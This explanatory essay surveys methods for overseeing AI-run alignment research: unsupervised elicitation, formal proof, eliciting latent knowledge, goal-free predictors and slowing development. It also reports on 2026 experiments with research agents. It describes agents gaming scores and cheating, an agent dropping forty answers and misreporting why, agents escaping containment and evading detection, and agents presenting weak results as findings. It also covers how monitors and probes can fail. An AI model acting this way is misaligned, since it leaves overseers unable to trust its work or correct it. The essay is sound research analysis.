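In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM made it work. Showing the model a few randomly labelled examples closed 53–93% of the performance gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so much of the gain must come from making the task's format clear. This weakens the ICM results as evidence that a model can supervise itself, because the benchmarks were easy to do well on.

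They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect coherence to help. It argues that choosing coherent labels works like a preference for simple explanations, with the pretrained model defining what counts as simple, and that a pretrained model is the best guide to simplicity available in practice. But if a false belief is widespread and consistent in human writing, the most coherent labels may express it.

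Much the same team (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) then built datasets to test methods when truth isn't the most prominent thing in the text. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they tested prompting methods and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Adding a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, picked at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation mattered less, and a change of tense hardly mattered. When public statements differed in both political leaning and factual accuracy, almost every method sorted them by politics, even when the prompt was about the facts.

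Another test was to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after seeing almost only safe ones, which is roughly what a company must do to find rare misconduct by its agents. The score was the chance of rating a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, the unsupervised methods scored no higher than 0.75. A probe trained on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with a smaller model. The higher score is a striking case of easy-to-hard generalisation, but nobody could have predicted either score from the training task.

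The methods also produced about the same confidence on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on maths. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training, or pooling many probes, helped in some cases but not reliably. Some of Canavan and colleagues' datasets are artificial, and they didn't test weak-to-strong training or fine-tuning. Their main worry is that without correct answers to compare with, people may not notice a failure until it does serious damage, and this still applies to those methods.

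### How would anyone know that it had worked?

Every experiment described here used tasks with known answers. Researchers cannot calculate PGR on a task that nobody can grade, because the formula uses the accuracy of both the trained model and a model trained on correct answers. A developer would have to trust that the training had generalised to that task.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* by distinguishing the true task, which is what people want an agent to do, from the training proxy, which is a related task that is easier to supervise. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, which is easy to mark because the results are already known.

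An agent that became good at the training proxy, predicting the results of existing evaluations, might well have learned what makes models honest or dishonest, which would help it design experiments. But if dishonest models recognise those evaluations and answer truthfully in them, the agent could predict every result correctly by learning that such models pass. Its own experiments might then miss the same dishonesty. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute conclude that the proxy is only as good as the evaluations behind it.

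Models' success at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, is weak evidence that good judgement generalises from checkable tasks to ones that are hard to supervise. According to the paper, people can judge writing fairly well, so developers can train models directly on their feedback.

One answer to the objection would be a theory of generalisation that could predict, before training, which proxies will transfer. It would have to explain why weak labels recovered half the gap on many language tasks but only a tenth in reward modelling. Recent papers work towards such a theory. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the effect as the elicitation of features that the strong model already has, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies what pretraining contributes. Better methods don't remove the need for a theory. *Trust Functions*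 (2026) proposes learning when to trust the weak teacher and aims to lose almost nothing to its mistakes, but a PGR near 1 on gradable tasks would still have to carry over to tasks that people can't grade.

The other answer is to get better at grading the true task. Debate or another oversight method might be too expensive for training but affordable for checking a sample of the trained agent's work. Relying on generalisation would then reduce the need for oversight but not remove it, and the check would have the same weaknesses as the oversight method it used.

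Researchers can also test training proxies with a form of sandwiching, in which a model trains on tasks that novices can supervise and experts mark its work on harder ones. If many proxies failed, developers would have good reason not to trust similar ones on harder work. Success would be weaker evidence, because even a proxy that transferred in 20 tests out of 20 could plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 14%, and that assumes the final task resembles those in the tests. A model that had learned to predict what experts would say would also pass every test, but it would repeat the experts' mistakes.

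Bowkis and colleagues suggest also drawing test tasks from research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. This partly avoids the problem, because the experimental results provide the answers. Projects whose results surprised the experts would be the most informative, because a model that only imitated expert opinion would get them wrong.

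## Can proof, model inspection or human-led research replace oversight by AI?

Oversight by AI judges and reliance on generalisation both leave people depending on an AI system's judgement of work they can't check. To try to avoid this, a team could accept only results that a program can verify, or find out what a model knows from its internal activity instead of judging its work. It could also use AI as a tool and keep a person in charge of every step. Some researchers want to build predictors without goals. Others would rather not build systems that need this kind of oversight, or would build them more slowly.

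### Work that a program can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof and accepts or rejects the whole. Mathematicians don't have to trust the author of a proof that passes, so they can leave the search for proofs entirely to AI systems.

OpenAI made rapid progress with AI-generated proofs in 2026. In February, it ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of a challenge called First Proof. According to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. By early August, a newer model had produced results on ten long-standing problems and written out each argument in Lean. A customer would have paid roughly $2,000 for the text the model generated to find all ten solutions, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics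 and theoretical computer science*.

In September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof concludes that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that around 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once. They found the proof after 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

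Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people wanted to know. An agent could prove something about every flow that satisfies two conditions, and Lean would accept the proof even if no flow satisfies both. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that, for the August results, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

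The Navier–Stokes proof is a good example. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for proving any one of four statements. OpenAI says it has proved the two labelled C and D, which allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid, so the proof doesn't by itself settle whether a fluid can break down when no force acts on it. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted a proof about Navier–Stokes would miss this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but "not without controversy".

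In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports.

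A specialist who needed a week for each of OpenAI's 722 AI-written manuscripts would take about 14 years to read them all. The proof assistant Lean could do most of the checking, but someone would still have to decide which results are important. OpenAI published the ones it judged significant enough. It had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians have also questioned whether the proofs are clear enough for others to understand and build on.

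### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend proof from mathematics to the effects of AI systems. They argue that testing alone can't give strong assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure and a system may recognise the test. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

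A guarantee of the kind they propose has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification describes, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system can remain a black box. People don't need to understand the proof either, since a program of a few hundred lines can be enough to check it. But they do have to get the specification and the world model right.

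Proof is realistic for some tasks. If an AI system translates a program from one language to another, the specification can require that both versions do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain kinds of security flaw. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make particular pathogens. A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

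In the flattery project, a team could try to prove that the analysis script counted every answer, which would have caught the agent that dropped forty. To prove that the retrained model doesn't flatter, the team would need a mathematical definition of flattery. Any simple definition would be a proxy, and a model trained to satisfy it could still flatter users in ways the definition didn't cover.

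Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 2, an AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language, so Constitutional AI would belong there. At level 7, the specification captures everything people might want in every situation. A specification for research judgement would need to be close to level 7, because nobody can write down formally what makes one research direction more promising than another.

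The world model can be wrong as well. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a proof that the system is safe in the model supports a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

that it is safe in reality. With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A system that works for months would need an extremely accurate model.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also expect AI systems to help by proposing and criticising specifications. This would probably be useful, but it would bring back some of the dependence on AI judgement that proof was supposed to remove. Someone who can't see what a specification leaves out would have to rely on the AI critic to notice.

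### Asking a model what it knows

People could inspect the model that produced a piece of research instead of checking the research itself. An agent that dropped forty answers to improve its result may represent that reason in its internal activity, even if its report gives a different one. If people could reliably read such reasons from that activity, they could ask the agent why it dropped the answers and believe the reply.

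*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why this is difficult. ARC is a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted footage looks good.

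Some sequences would tamper with the cameras, so that the footage still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor may have to represent both the theft and the tampering to forecast this footage correctly. If so, it contains the information that the diamond is gone, which people can't get from watching the footage.

The obvious remedy is to train a second network, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions about the vault. People supply the answers for cases where they are sure. But two very different reporters would fit those answers:

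| What happened | What the cameras show | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Reporter that predicts what people would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only genuine footage, it doesn't favour the honest reporter over one that predicts people's opinion. If it also contains faked footage, people will wrongly label those cases "yes", and training will favour the reporter that predicts their opinion. Easy-to-hard generalisation has the same ambiguity, but here developers can use the predictor's internal activity as well as its answers.

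They could, for example, penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that reading off what the predictor represents is simpler than simulating a person's opinion. The penalty would backfire if the predictor represented the world in terms very different from ours, because translating those terms might be more complicated than simulating the person. Christiano and colleagues presented the question as an open problem, and it is still unsolved.

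A solution would make many hard-to-supervise tasks much easier, but people would still have to ask the right questions. If they ask only whether the diamond is there, an honest reporter won't mention that it is scratched. The reporter's answers are also limited to what the predictor represents, so if the predictor's prediction of how a new model will behave is wrong, an honest answer will be wrong too.

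### Explanations that people don't have to understand

ARC has since worked on mechanistic explanations, which account for a model's output in terms of the computation that produced it. ARC hopes that programs will find and use these explanations, because an explanation of a large model might be far too long for people to follow.

On an ordinary day, the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond because it represents a diamond reflecting light into the camera. If a thief has faked the footage, the predictor forecasts the same picture for a different reason. A program with an explanation of the ordinary forecasts could check whether that explanation also accounts for the new one and raise an alarm if it doesn't, without needing any examples of theft.

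People would have to choose the ordinary cases, and if the diamond was already missing in some of them, theft would look normal. They would also have to interpret the alarms, because a new lamp in the vault might change the computation as much as a thief would.

Explanations might also help estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a billion requests. A million tests would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. If an explanation showed that the behaviour requires two internal conditions, one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other of 1 in 100,000, multiplying them would give the correct rate without anyone having to observe a failure. But this assumes that the conditions are independent. If the same kind of request triggers both, the real rate could be as high as 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the estimate. *Obstacles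 in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) treats estimating such low probabilities as one of the obstacles to ARC's programme.

Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, already has simpler tools, but their results are uneven. The best linear probe in Canavan and colleagues' test on malicious command sequences had an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because misconduct is rare, a probe with that score could still produce mostly false alarms. If its scores for safe and malicious sequences followed two bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the malicious sequences would mean flagging about 23% of the safe ones. If one sequence in 1,000 were malicious, only about one flag in 280 would be right.

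A probe like this could help people decide which cases to look at first, but they would still have to judge those cases themselves. Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers is easier than interpreting its internal activity, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Keeping the researcher in charge

People could also use AI without giving agents whole projects. In 2023, Nicholas Kees and a researcher who writes as janus proposed "cyborgism", which uses language models to extend a person's own thinking. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction from the same year, describes the aim as using the models' general-purpose intelligence while people stay in control.

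A researcher might write half a page about why models flatter, have a language model continue it in ten ways, keep the continuation that contains an idea she hadn't thought of, and carry on writing from there. The model has no task to finish, and she decides at every step what is worth pursuing. Supporters hoped to speed up alignment research in particular, but recognised that the same methods could also speed up research on making AI more capable.

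Human time limits how much faster this can make research. If people do a share h of the work and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If judgement takes up a fifth of the flattery project and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only make it five times as fast. To go twenty times as fast, the team would have to cut its own share of the original work below 5%, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to delegate more of the judgement to get there.

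Some scientists already work with AI in roughly this way. In The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team at the time, says the models are particularly good at making connections between fields. He says a scientist can find a collaborator in one neighbouring field, but not in a thousand.

Such work depends heavily on the right person's judgement. In October 2025, Weil and other senior figures at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several open mathematical problems. Mathematicians quickly pointed out that it had found existing solutions in old papers, and Weil and his colleagues deleted their posts. Finding forgotten solutions was useful in itself, as Weil later said, but recognising what the model had done required knowledge of the literature.

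The most serious evidence against this approach is Anthropic's trial, in which analysts made every final decision but mostly followed their agent. A tool that offers ten continuations without recommending one might influence people less than an agent that argues for one option. But all ten come from the same model, so a researcher may never see the ideas it tends to leave out. Her judgement isn't independent of the model, even if she can exercise it at every step.

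### Predictors without goals

An AI judge would be easier to trust if it had no stake in how people used its verdicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose such a system, called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with a second part that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. It could help scientists design experiments, estimate whether an AI agent's next action would cause harm, and support research into building more capable AI safely.

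Current training can produce unwanted goals in two ways, according to Yoshua Bengio's team. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Training on approval then rewards answers for their effect on the evaluator. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop an alternative, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

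*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument for the design, which depends on two changes to training.

One concerns the data, in which the system distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true". In the flattery project, it would record that the agent reported a fall in flattery from 14% to 9%. "Flattery fell" would be a separate statement, and the predictor would estimate the probability of that and of other explanations, such as the agent having dropped data. The aim is for the system to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

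The other change is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. It learns from a fixed dataset, and developers are not allowed to choose between versions based on how well they performed after release. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as avoiding the feedback loop that would otherwise teach the system to manipulate people.

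Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the release would raise the odds of harm. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% if the system withholds the answer and 3% if it releases it. Releasing the answer then roughly triples the odds, so the system would withhold it if people had set the limit at double.

Bengio and colleagues support the design with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

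P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If predictors were generated at random and grouped by how well they fit the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a billion instead, the bound rises to one in a thousand.

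They argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind would take many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needed 30 wrong safety estimates, each with a one in ten chance, the probability of all 30 occurring would be 10⁻³⁰. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful outcomes. These are reasonable arguments, but nobody has measured either quantity in a working system. The figure of 10⁻³⁰ also assumes that the errors are independent, but a single misconception could cause all 30. The bound does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

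The 2026 paper also doesn't explain how to build the program that sorts claims from facts, only what it has to achieve. It acknowledges that the design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network might contain beliefs that it can't express in words. Its argument covers only the predictor, not an agent built around it. In November 2026, Be Giant described LawZero as still building the system.

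People would still have to decide which outcomes count as harm, how much risk to accept and what is worth doing. Bengio and colleagues treat a sentence like "Red is the best color" as a record of someone's preference, and their guarantees don't cover questions of preference. Whether a follow-up experiment deserves the next month of work is partly such a question. The team could ask how likely the experiment is to change its estimate by more than two percentage points, then decide whether that is worth a month.

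### Building less, or more slowly

The most direct way to avoid unreliable oversight is not to build systems that need it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points to incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat at their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had argued in 2025 that developers should carefully evaluate any extremely severe risk of unknown likelihood before taking it.

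Developers needn't give up AI research. They could instead restrict what a system knows, which actions it can take or how far ahead it can plan. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an agent that learns only mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover. Such an agent would need little human oversight, but it couldn't check whether a new model flatters its users.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of AI progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators let more people examine the work, but they don't slow it down. Slowing down requires agreement between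 competitors, and ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

A moderate slowdown would do surprisingly little for the quality of review. Take again the reviewer who can check five results a day, in a group whose agents get 10% of their results wrong:

| Results per day | Wrong results she misses | Share of all results |
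|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 4.6 | 9.2% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2% |

Halving the pace of AI agents halves the number of errors, but each result is almost as likely to be wrong as before. If a human reviewer can read only a twentieth of the agents' original output, she makes a large difference only when they slow to about that level. The effect of a single slowdown is also temporary. If the agents' output doubled every year while the number of reviewers grew by 20%, each reviewer's workload would return to its original level about 16 months after the output was halved.

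The better argument for slowing down is that it gives people time to develop better methods and to discover errors before anyone builds on them. The value of a pause therefore depends on what people do with it. Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI, for example in medicine, and a careful company that does it alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Deciding when to resume also requires someone to judge whether the next system is safe, often with the same evidence that was too weak to justify continuing.

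### How the approaches compare

A research group could combine several of these approaches. In the flattery project, it could prove that the script counted every answer, use a probe to pick out suspicious transcripts for people to read, and use a predictor to estimate whether the result would hold for a larger model. The group would still have to decide what counts as flattery and whether the remedy is good enough to release.

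| Approach | What people delegate | What they must still judge | How far it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Finding proofs and verified programs | Whether the specification and the world model capture what matters | Very far where people can write a formal specification, hardly at all on fuzzy tasks |
| Inspecting the model | The research, and reading out what the model represents | What to ask, which cases count as normal and what an alarm means | Potentially as far as the model's knowledge, but no reliable method exists yet |
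| Human-led research | Ideas, drafts and literature searches | Every decision along the way | Until human time runs out: at most fivefold if people do a fifth of the work |
| Predictors without goals | Estimating how likely claims and harms are | What counts as harm, how much risk to accept and what is worth studying | Perhaps far on factual questions, but the safety argument is still untested |
| Building less or more slowly | Only work that people have time to check | Which systems to forgo, how long to wait and when to resume | No faster than people can review, unless the extra time produces better methods |

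## What happened when AI agents were given research to do?

In 2026, AI agents beat human researchers on several alignment problems where a computer could score every attempt. When researchers instead gave agents an open question and asked for a paper, the experts who read the papers rejected them.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The agents that learned to skip their weak teacher were part of an experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better methods of weak-to-strong supervision. The problem suits agents because it has a numerical score, the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means a method closes the whole gap.

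Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, where it proposed ideas, wrote code and trained models. The agents shared findings on a forum and could reuse one another's code. To get a score, an agent sent the strong model's predictions to a separate server that held the correct answers. The researchers didn't prescribe a procedure, because agents with a fixed sequence of steps had done worse during development. The fixed steps made them start full experiments before they had run a small test of the assumption behind an idea.

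The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison was unequal, since two people spent a week adjusting published methods while nine agents could invent any method. The 0.97 is also somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions as often as they wanted, so the test data guided their search as well as measuring its result.

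Results on other data are better evidence. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking solutions to maths problems and 0.47 on checking code, where most human-tuned methods scored around 0.2. A second method worked on maths but failed on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's unaided guesses, which were much worse for code.

The researchers then used Anthropic's production training system to try one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the kind of model the method was meant for. The method had closed most of the gap between two small models, with a PGR of 0.78, but here it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect, perhaps rightly, that they failed to bring out what the larger model knew, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preference.

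### Why different starting points helped

Wen and colleagues ran the experiment in two ways. In one, they gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely worded research direction to start from. In the other, the agents chose their own. The agents with assigned directions improved faster and ended with a higher score. The others soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

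A simple model shows what crowding costs. Suppose the pay-offs of the nine directions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The best of the nine then exceeds the average direction by an expected

√(1 − ρ) × 1.49

This is 1.49 if the directions are unrelated, but only 0.66 if the agents pursue close variants of one idea (ρ = 0.8). The forum probably made variety even more valuable, because once one agent found a good direction, the others could switch to it.

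The agents did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance than when they were given loose directions. The pool leaned towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

People often argue that AI systems lack research taste, the ability to pick promising directions. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or only variety. Their argument depends on being able to score the results, though. Trying nine directions helps only if someone can tell afterwards which of them worked, and on a fuzzy task, judging the results may take as much taste as choosing a good direction at the start.

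### Ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described a larger experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Another was sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, which is similar to the problem in the flattery project.

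For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Altogether, the agents produced 1,601 methods.

The researchers chose three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, they measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

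closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these figures, which is the k-th root of the product of k numbers. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it closes none of the gap on any one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by neglecting one benchmark. This mattered because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise.

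There were other precautions too:

- The researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden. The agents never saw it and didn't know it existed.
- Before training, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and why it should work. The system froze this text, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale once it knew the result.
- An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying the behaviour of a more capable model.
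- The researchers put the best method through Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the conversation.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better than the untrained model in almost all the Petri audits. Agents that had only learned the quirks of their benchmarks would probably not have passed these tests.

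Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes its fixes for ten alignment failures as working without degrading the models' capabilities. But scores for following instructions fell with all ten fixes, and with five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. These methods still passed the capability check because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be noise, but if the training had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be one in 1,024. The results aren't fully independent, because several runs started from the same model, but it still seems likely that the training made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged.

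### Were the agents better than people?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents' lead over the best human idea was much smaller, about 20%. The human researchers also never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' search took hours, so their earliest ideas usually didn't beat the best human one.

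The agents' figure is also biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and random variation in training and testing had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest score would be about 2.65 standard deviations, or eight points, too high. The human ideas had three training runs each, and averaging them would reduce the standard deviation to 1.7 points, so the best of seven equally good human ideas would score only about 2.3 points too high. The agents would therefore seem to lead by five or six points even if all the ideas were equally good.

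A bias of this size could explain part of the sycophancy result, where the agents closed 26% of the gap and the best human idea closed 12%, according to charts by Chen and colleagues, but it couldn't explain the jailbreak result, where the figures were 67% and 10%. Retraining the winning method several times and scoring it afresh would remove most of the bias.

Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as 30 that didn't, and giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference. This seems to contradict the weak-to-strong experiment, where different starting points helped a lot, possibly because the agents could already find a workable method for most of these failures in published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7%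 of the gap instead of 29.4%, but that compares only one run of each kind.

A retitled version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), makes more modest claims about the same main results. It drops "reliably" from the title, says general capability is "largely" preserved, and describes the human methods as "one-shot". The original also argued that this research is comparatively safe to automate because an "objective benchmark" determines whether a fix works. The new version changes this to "pre-specified benchmarks", which is more accurate because people selected the benchmarks as proxies and AI judges marked the answers on some of them.

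The last experiment comes closest to what AI companies might want to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, had closed 72%. But the agent was now trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. It also covered only the ten failures, whereas Anthropic's own training must address many others.

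### Agents that gamed the score

In both experiments, agents tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. Nobody on the weak-to-strong team had predicted the tricks, and when one loophole was closed, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict. Some shortcuts worked on harder questions that the researchers had set aside for testing, because the same pattern appeared in both sets of data. Wen and colleagues concluded that ideas from agents need testing on entirely new datasets.

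Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the full record of every attempt afterwards, including the agent's reasoning, and then had Claude Opus 4.8 review each suspicious case. They confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent tried to exploit random variation in the scores. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method.

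The true rate could be higher, because the same model did the research and reviewed it, and as reviewer it may have overlooked tricks that seemed reasonable to it as researcher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Working in teams may add to the problem. An Anthropic study published in April 2026 found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

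### Two papers that experts rejected

Most research has no score for an agent to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents do on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't made them public. The researchers gave each paper's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

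| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both reviews were clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and they had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they dismissed these directions after testing them on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

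Each agent finished with hours to spare and more than half of its budget for the model unspent, although the instructions encouraged it to use the rest. The agents also ignored rules on the length of the paper and on how long to spend exploring.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers were right, and they raised many of the objections that human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work and couldn't use the criticism to improve the research.

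Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also worked on the question for months, and nobody tested what a human team could have done in six days. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that two of its authors are known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress, which could have influenced their work. Members of the team also disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just become stuck on their early conclusions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

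Asking the original authors takes a lot of expert time, but ordinary peer review would have been a poor substitute. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones. If each of ten papers had a 20% chance of acceptance, there would be an 89% chance that at least one got in.

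### Runs that people misread

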